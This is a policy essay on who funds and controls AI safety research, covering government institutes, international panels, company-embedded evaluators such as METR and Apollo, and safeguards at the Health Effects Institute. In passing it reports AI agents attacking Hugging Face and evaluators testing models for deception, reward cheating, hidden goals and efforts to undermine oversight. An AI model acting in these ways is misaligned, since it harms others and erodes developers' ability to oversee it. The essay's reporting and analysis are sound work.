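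On 29 September the White House also announced a voluntary agreement with AI companies. The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". More than a month later, the administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing it.

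### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

Both could turn out to be right, since RAND's closeness to its military patrons helped spread its mistakes as well as its sound advice. The new arrangement is worrying because it is informal. If the White House had formally taken over the centre, a congressional committee could ask who had approved each report. An informal request to delay or soften a finding may leave no record, and the staff who receive it have no permanent director to refuse on their behalf.

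The centre is also very small for its job. It still gets about $10 million a year, which is roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget by the Associated Press's estimate and less than a tenth of Resolution's base grant from Coefficient Giving. The centre tries to do more with its limited resources through partnerships. It has signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers outsiders jobs, guest research posts and collaborations.

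### What could Congress change?

Because the centre was created by executive action, Congress has influenced it mainly through funding. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

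An authorisation only sets a ceiling on funding, and Congress has to vote the money separately. A law could also require the centre to exist and still let the White House decide what it published. To protect the centre's findings, Congress would have to add a duty to publish them, with a narrow exception for dangerous details.

Obernolte has also been working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader bill that would write the centre into law, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. The override makes the bill harder to pass. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill then before the House. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027, and their supporters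 will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House Science Committee, told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, 2026) that AI would be one of her legislative priorities. She also wants to write "more prescriptive" spending laws that give agencies less freedom to withhold or redirect money. This could help the centre, since Congress can attach conditions to money that the government needs. But the president can veto a bill, and a committee hearing can reveal interference without stopping it.

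### Federal grants for AI safety

The government also supports the field through research grants to universities. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It funded research on making systems that learn from data behave safely, including in situations their designers had not foreseen. The first awards totalled $10.9 million.

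The partnership combined the philanthropists' money and interest in a neglected subject with the NSF's expert reviewers and reputation in university departments. Neither partner could easily have provided all of this alone. A young professor could show colleagues that her safety research had won a federal grant, which counted for more in many departments than funding from a donor they did not know.

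The programme invited applications in two rounds. The second closed in January 2024, a year before Trump returned to office, so his administration did not shut the programme to new applicants. Researchers drawn to a subject by a two-round scheme have no assurance of another grant, as Weaver's biophysicists found in the 1930s.

All federal grants have become less secure since 2025. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the government's cost-cutting team started many terminations at the NSF and the White House also identified awards to cut. The administration mainly targeted work on diversity and climate change, not AI safety. But if officials outside the agency can cancel a grant that passed expert review, researchers in any field have to consider whether their subject might be next. Political appointees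 have also begun deciding on new awards.

The administration has not rejected alignment research. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the military's research agency, the NSF and the centre work together on understanding how models reach their outputs, keeping them under control and making them harder to attack. An AI safety researcher could describe much of her work in those terms without changing it, but research on biased hiring software would be harder to fit in.

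### Other national designs

Other governments have made different choices about who runs their institutes and whether companies must cooperate.

| Body | Who controls leadership | Main funding | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Commerce Department | Congress | None; voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Can demand information and access, and impose fines through the Commission |
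| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal government; a charity runs its academic research | Federal government | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | A public agency under the industry ministry | National government | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Government agencies | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Its member institutions | Largely its members | None |

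The EU AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and can evaluate the models itself if the documents are not enough. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the Act's timetable, it gained the power in August 2026 to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

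This gives the office a right that British MPs want for their own institute. But the office is part of the Commission, which appoints its head and chooses the panel's members. The Commission also wants European AI companies to grow and has to negotiate trade with the United States. A legal mandate makes it harder for a company to refuse a test, but politicians can still decide that a particular test would be inconvenient.

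Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with a modest C$50 million over five years, and placed some of the research outside the government. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs one stream of research, which follows ministers' priorities. CIFAR, a charity that had supported Canadian AI researchers for decades, runs the other, in which academics propose their own projects and experts review them. Ministers can still cut the budget, but they would find it hard to steer an individual project in CIFAR's stream without CIFAR noticing. The institute has no right to test AI developers' models.

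Japan put its institute in a public agency that already dealt with software and computer security, and involved several ministries in its work. Its first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company. This makes it easier to turn research into advice businesses will use. Japan's 2025 law on AI relies on cooperation and sets no penalties, so a company can decline the institute's requests.

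In 2024, Singapore made an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute. Two government agencies had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million. Unlike civil servants, its researchers are academics who can publish in the usual way and have a university's protection. The government can still use the next grant to influence them, but it would have to go through the university.

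China's AI safety association, announced in February 2025, is mostly a shared name for institutions that already existed, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state research academy for information technology. It gives foreign governments someone to talk to and lets respected Chinese scientists speak about catastrophic risks under an officially accepted label. Its members do the research with their own staff and money, so no single budget cut could end it, but most of them depend on the same state. The association itself has little capacity to run tests.

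### An international network drops "safety"

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

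The network's new title describes its work fairly well. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results to see whether a finding depends on who ran the test. In an exercise led by Singapore, they tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A single institute might have missed this, because few have staff who can judge a harmful answer in Kiswahili, Korean and Farsi. The network has also published a list of good practices and open questions in AI measurement.

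Removing the word "safety" probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. This seems a reasonable concession as long as the members continue to study dangerous abilities, since much of their work is measurement anyway. The network has no treaty and cannot make members share results, so its openness depends on what its most important members choose to share. If the American centre cannot publish what it learns about American models, its partners cannot check those findings by repeating the tests.

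### Two panels that confer standing

Governments have also created two panels of scientists that review evidence but do not run laboratories. They matter to AI safety researchers because officials who would never read an alignment paper may read a summary backed by a government or the UN.

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley summit. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it and provides its staff. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A panel of government nominees comments on drafts but cannot veto any of the text. Climate scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have less freedom, because governments approve the summary of each major report line by line.

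Line-by-line approval is slow and tends to weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a text cannot easily disown it later. The AI report does not require this approval, so governments have less power to delay or weaken it but can disown it more easily. The United States took part in the first edition, published in January 2025, but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine. The second edition still appeared in February 2026, and the United States was unable to change its findings.

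The report depends heavily on one government and one chair. If Britain stopped paying for the staff, someone else would have to take over quickly. LawZero, the nonprofit run by the chair, Bengio, is also seeking public money, and a report that finds large gaps in AI safety research could help its case. The report's many contributors and published references give readers some protection, because they can check claims against the evidence, and a rotating chair would give them more.

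The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel writes an annual summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but it may not tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside its remit.

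These rules let governments control the panel's membership and limits, while the scientists write the text. Balancing regions and backgrounds makes the panel more representative than a group chosen by one chair, but it may leave fewer seats for specialists in frontier models. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, arguing that governing AI was not the UN's business. Two Americans still serve on the panel, because members do not represent their governments.

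## How far do AI companies decide what outside safety researchers can study?

The scientists on these international panels review published evidence, and much of the evidence about the most capable models comes from the companies that build them. Researchers who want to add to that evidence usually depend on a frontier developer for something, such as a future job, a grant, free computing power, or permission to examine a model or publish their findings.

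### Jobs, grants and neglected topics

Companies have become the main employers of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41% went to companies and 42% to universities in 2011. By 2022, about 71% went to companies and 20% to universities. These job prospects may influence which thesis topics students choose.

Delaney, Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered models deliberately misaligned for study, risks from many AI systems interacting, or systems designed to be safe from the start. The researchers doubted that companies would gain much more reason to study these subjects. That forecast was partly wrong, because Anthropic has since trained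 a model to pursue a hidden goal and set teams of researchers to uncover it.

In 2025 Strauss and colleagues compared research on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. About an eighth of the 9,439 papers concerned safety and reliability. They found that the companies increasingly focused on work done before release, and that there were large gaps in research on AI in healthcare and finance, addictive features and misinformation. Universities could fill some of these gaps, but the best evidence on how people use a chatbot is in its maker's records. If a company neglects a question about how people use its chatbot and keeps the records private, other researchers will struggle to study it.

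Company grants are useful but can be short-lived. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for research on aligning systems more capable than humans. OpenAI's team on the subject helped set the topics, but the company disbanded that team five months later. Free computing influences research more subtly, because a researcher with credits for one company's models will tend to study those models and will find it expensive to switch.

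### The case for working inside a company

The companies argue that outsiders need access to their models and staff to do much of the most important safety research, and they are largely right. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test, among other things, whether the model would deceive people, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. But researchers can learn little from testing a nearly finished model about whether training rewarded it for cheating, or what it does when the company's own engineers use it. To find out, they need training records, saved copies of the model from partway through training, and conversations with the people who made the decisions.

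Some of this information would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes letting outside experts see it and then tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

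All this is a good argument for giving outsiders access, but a much weaker one for letting the company choose which of its models they may examine or which employees they may talk to.

### What the contracts allow

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving staff of the nonprofit METR employee-like access, which it compared to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

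OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Their agreements are narrower than Altman's promise.

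Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms of access. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. It can use a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

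Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI and METR agreed on which run to study, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

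| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can study | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Broad, employee-like access to internal tools | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
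| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, including saved versions of the model | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term. Companies sometimes use these models to build the next ones, and the public has no other way to learn how they behave. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so senior people will read them. But the committee is part of the organisation that controls OpenAI, and nobody outside could see the warnings it would have to act on.

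The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. When an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A company has a fair reason to stop rumours from appearing as findings, but an employee with a serious worry may not want her employer to know that she raised it.

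Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal messages, where staff discuss problems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

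Goodfire, by contrast, studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but an evaluator should not have to weigh a possible sale to the company it is evaluating.

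### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The first large test of such terms concerned the sensitive question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, safety researchers and governments will have less time to respond to each new model.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how fast the company was improving its models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access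 to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this estimate on an index combining scores from many tests, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

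Readers could examine those numbers but not most of the evidence behind METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed.

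Public versions of company documents can omit details that would help readers, as two versions of an Anthropic document show. In August the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible but omitted how close the figure was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

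On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British parliamentary committee that had called for legal access to models nine days earlier, asked Anthropic for the full report and the reasons for the redactions. On 4 December the company refused to provide the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

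Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and said that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

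Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than ordinary commercial secrecy. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would increase that danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. Byrne has the stronger argument about confidential disclosure. Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the material. A copy given to the committee could leak, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few MPs and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room.

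The redactions are also not evidence that Anthropic suppressed an unwelcome conclusion, since the company left the main finding in even though it was unflattering. Tobacco companies, by contrast, used their control over research to keep damaging findings from the public. Here the public received the finding, but the redactions removed the information needed to check it.

### Would an evaluator put its access at risk?

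Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks conflicts of interest would probably force METR to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

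METR's record is better than this suggests. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response, but METR told readers to refer to its original review. Anyone who read only the revised report would not have known how weak the first version was.

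METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had kept working with METR after the first criticism and given it more access. This reflects well on both, though METR did not ask the company to give up a product in either review.

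Gyges is right that the companies hold the power. Britain's institute has no legal right to test a model before release, and METR has no right to work inside Anthropic. An evaluator who refuses payment still depends on the company for the material it studies, much as RAND depended on the air force for secret files. Even if it never softens a finding, it may choose next year's questions based on what it expects the company to allow.

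How much a company redacts also seems to depend on the subject. In February and March 2026, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for signs that they might act against their developers. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence of a model's misbehaviour may embarrass a company, but it may help competitors much less than data on how quickly, and by what means, the company improves its models. Outside readers can therefore expect to learn more about misbehaviour than about the speed and methods of improvement, even if evaluators study both equally well.

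Ajeya Cotra, who has written widely on AI risk, doubts that privileged access can replace open evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Without the established rules that a bank examiner can compare accounts with, an AI evaluator often has to make a judgement, and other scientists cannot improve on it unless they see what it was based on. When METR's access began, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

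Companies can also affect when a finding is published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published in September for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers often give software makers such a period, because attackers could otherwise use a flaw before anyone fixed it. The practice works best with a fixed deadline, because without one a company can describe almost any delay as time to finish the repair.

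### Who should pay the evaluators?

METR and Transluce avoid one conflict of interest by taking no fees from the companies, but other evaluators do take them. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture in September to place evaluators inside the company, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. When several companies pay into one fund, no single company can punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing all the money, though the companies may still share an interest in avoiding certain questions.

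The AI Safety Fund is a small example of pooled money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and announced the fund with several philanthropists that October. It had more than $10 million, about a sixteenth of what Coefficient Giving later committed to Resolution. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, with advice from independent experts, company staff and experienced grantmakers. The Forum took over when Meridian closed in 2025, so the companies' own association now runs a fund that an outside organisation used to manage.

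The fund has asked for research on model testing, risks to biological and computer security, AI agents and synthetic content. These subjects are worthwhile, and an independent academic may well do the tests better than a company would, but the companies also need these tests for their own safety policies. A fund that developers pay for is less likely to support research on whether competition between developers makes their safety promises unreliable.

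Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it later brought in universities, charities and news organisations. Its board was designed to have equal numbers of members from inside and outside the companies. In 2019 it listed ten requirements for software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that American courts had largely failed to meet them. It also helped to launch a database of AI incidents that any researcher can use.

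Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership in October 2020. It said that it had not seen membership change the companies' attitudes, that civil society's role was shrinking, and that it disagreed with the Partnership over banning technologies such as facial recognition. One resignation does not show that the companies controlled the agenda, and other campaigners stayed. But an organisation that works by consensus can take bold positions most easily when none of its important members has much to lose. The Partnership's firm position on court software did little harm to the large technology companies, whereas a call to ban facial recognition would have affected products that some of them sold.

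## Which rules have protected research bodies from their funders?

Like the Partnership on AI, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) depends partly on money from companies with a stake in its conclusions. Carmakers help fund the Boston nonprofit, which studies how vehicle exhaust affects people. HEI has survived since 1980 by combining several safeguards, the best known of which is a second funder with opposite interests.

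### Two funders who distrusted each other

In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry argued over the science behind exhaust limits, and each distrusted the other's studies. The Health Effects Institute traces its origin to 1978 and 1979, when the EPA's head and industry chief executives sought research that both sides could trust. They agreed to share the core costs about equally. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed for refusing to drop his demand for the White House tapes.

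The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the board. The board then appoints two committees of scientists without asking the sponsors. The institute explains in *HEI's Research and Review Processes* what each committee does:

1. HEI consults its sponsors, other organisations and scientists, and writes a five-year plan.
2. The Research Committee chooses a subject and invites applications. A panel judges their scientific quality, and the committee recommends studies.
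3. The board examines how the committee made its choice and gives final approval.
4. The Research Committee follows each study until the investigators submit their final report, and then takes no further part.
5. The Review Committee, which had no say in choosing the study, assesses the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
6. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the results.

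The second committee matters because people who chose a study and oversaw it for years will want it to have gone well. HEI's reviewers criticise work that HEI paid for. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels of Ambient Air Pollution* describes three HEI studies, each covering 7 million to 69 million people. The review panel praised their size and methods but also set out their limitations.

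Sponsors have no part in selecting or judging studies, but they help shape the five-year plan, which gives them some control over the agenda. Having two sponsors limits the harm this can do, since the EPA may want to pursue a subject that carmakers would avoid, but it gives no protection on subjects that both would rather avoid.

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, whose American companies sponsor HEI, also ran a German research group that was funded only by the car industry. In 2014 that group paid a laboratory in New Mexico to expose ten monkeys to diesel exhaust. Some of the exhaust came from a Volkswagen that the company had secretly programmed to run cleaner in tests. The group had scientific advisers, but none of its funders stood to gain from an unflattering result. It closed in 2017.

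### Rechecking the evidence for a pollution limit

HEI's best-known project tested other people's research. In 1997 the EPA relied heavily on two studies when it set its first limit on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, by researchers at Harvard, reported on 8,111 adults followed for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). The other study used data that the American Cancer Society had collected on about half a million people, with less detail about each person.

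Industry groups and members of Congress doubted the results and wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The EPA, Congress and industry then all asked HEI to examine the studies. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to test whether outsiders with the original data would get the same results, and whether other reasonable methods would give similar ones.

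In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first checked a sample of the original records for errors and repeated the calculations. They then tried different statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out, in case poverty, for example, explained why polluted cities had more deaths.

The new figures almost matched the old ones. The gap in death rates between the most and least polluted cities was 28% instead of 26% in the Harvard study, and 18% instead of 17% in the Cancer Society study. *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment*, a later review, reports that income, poverty, unemployment and education in each area did not explain the link in the Cancer Society data. But Krewski's team also found that the risk was greater among people with less schooling, and that sulphur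 dioxide was linked to deaths too. Fine particles might therefore not have been the only cause.

The Health Effects Institute published all this in July 2000 in its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study*, and the EPA's limit survived years of litigation. The institute says people applauded the work as a landmark, but it is an interested party, and not everyone accepted the result. In 2013 a House committee voted to subpoena the EPA for the same raw data. Steve Milloy, a former coal executive quoted in *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* (Reilly, 2025), still called the EPA's statements about fine particles "all lies". A reanalysis can show that the calculations were right, but opponents of the resulting regulation may go on fighting it.

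Even so, HEI's mixed funding made its verdict harder to dismiss. *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer and Diesel Exhaust* was sponsored by industry, and its researchers expected from the outset that critics might suspect the sponsors of influencing the work. Their calculations may have been as careful as HEI's, but readers had less reason to assume so. Krewski's team, like METR at Anthropic, published conclusions from confidential material, but HEI withheld participants' personal information rather than a company's secrets.

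### How secure is the Health Effects Institute in 2026?

HEI has little money in reserve, and its air pollution programme no longer has anything close to equal funding from government and industry. EPA grants for the programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, according to the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (Health Effects Institute, 2025). The EPA also paid $5.1 million for energy research, mainly on oil and gas, which HEI Energy oversees with the same two-committee design. The government therefore still supplied more than half of HEI's $13.3 million income.

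HEI spent $15.7 million that year. Its net assets fell to $5.9 million, and donors had restricted the use of all but $2.1 million, which was enough to cover less than two months of spending.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) describes a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, so the annual average has dropped from $5 million to $3 million before inflation. The EPA has committed the whole $15 million, which gives HEI some protection if the agency's budget shrinks. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that for 2027 the president requested $4.20 billion for the agency and a House committee approved $7.04 billion. But the EPA could still cancel the grant. In spring 2025 it cancelled many university grants midway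 because they no longer fitted the administration's priorities.

A more serious problem is that HEI's two funders may no longer want different things. The federal record lists clean air among the new grant's goals, along with restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs. The money came from the EPA office that writes air pollution rules. At the time, the agency was dissolving its separate research office and moving some of the staff into a new one under the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin. Chris Frey, who had led the old office under President Biden, told Reilly that this meant "eliminating scientific independence". Representative Scott Franklin took the opposite view in his 2026 *Opening Statement of Chairman Scott Franklin at EPA Research Science Hearing*, saying the new office would help to base regulation on trustworthy science.

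HEI has continued to publish findings that support regulation. In February 2025 it released a study showing that national limits on exhaust had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local schemes to cut congestion had done little. Such studies take years, so any effect of the new funding on HEI's choice of subjects would not be visible yet.

### Who can stop a report?

HEI's promise to publish every result prevents the most obvious abuse, which is a funder suppressing findings it dislikes. In the late 1980s the drug company Boots paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid medicine with cheaper versions, under a contract that let Boots block publication. Dong found that the cheaper drugs worked equally well. A leading medical journal was about to print her paper in 1995 when she withdrew it under threat of a lawsuit, and it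 did not appear until 1997. During those two years, patients and insurers kept paying for a more expensive drug with no good reason to think it was better.

A funder can avoid keeping a promise to publish by ending the work before there is a report. In 2026 the EPA terminated a contract with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a report on how pollution and other hazards combine to harm people. NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026) says the agency gave no public explanation and campaigners filed a freedom of information request on 26 May to find out why. Researchers could still use HEI's own guide to the subject, published eight months earlier.

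A stronger contract would release enough money at the start to finish the report, and would let the researchers publish what they had if the funder withdrew. It should also set a deadline for the funder's comments.

### Money the donor cannot take back

An endowment protects a research body against a funder's threat to withdraw money. The donor gives a capital sum outright, and the institution funds its work from the investment income. This is expensive, and the Santa Fe Institute had to start without an endowment. Wallsten estimates that $250 million would support about $12 million of research a year, so the donor has to provide roughly twenty times the annual budget.

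Meta, which owns Facebook, chose a cheaper version for its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on disputes over what people may post. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back any of this $280 million if it dislikes a decision. But the board spends the capital as well as the income, and at Wallsten's rate the whole sum would yield only about $13 million a year. The board will therefore need further contributions, and its members know these are likely to come from Meta.

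The trust also leaves the board dependent on Meta to accept its advice on general policies, because only the board's rulings on individual posts are binding. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the company for acting hastily, which suggests that secure money made it easier to speak out. But the board could not make Meta consult it first. Wallsten adds that the board concentrates on individual posts because they are concrete and manageable, though other questions about a company of that size may matter more.

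The choice of trustees matters as much as the money, because a donor who appoints them can influence an endowment for decades without asking for the money back. Wallsten would give donors no seats on the board, no veto and no right to reclaim funds, stagger the trustees' terms, and publish the rules on conflicts of interest.

### Ministers set the budget and scientists choose the grants

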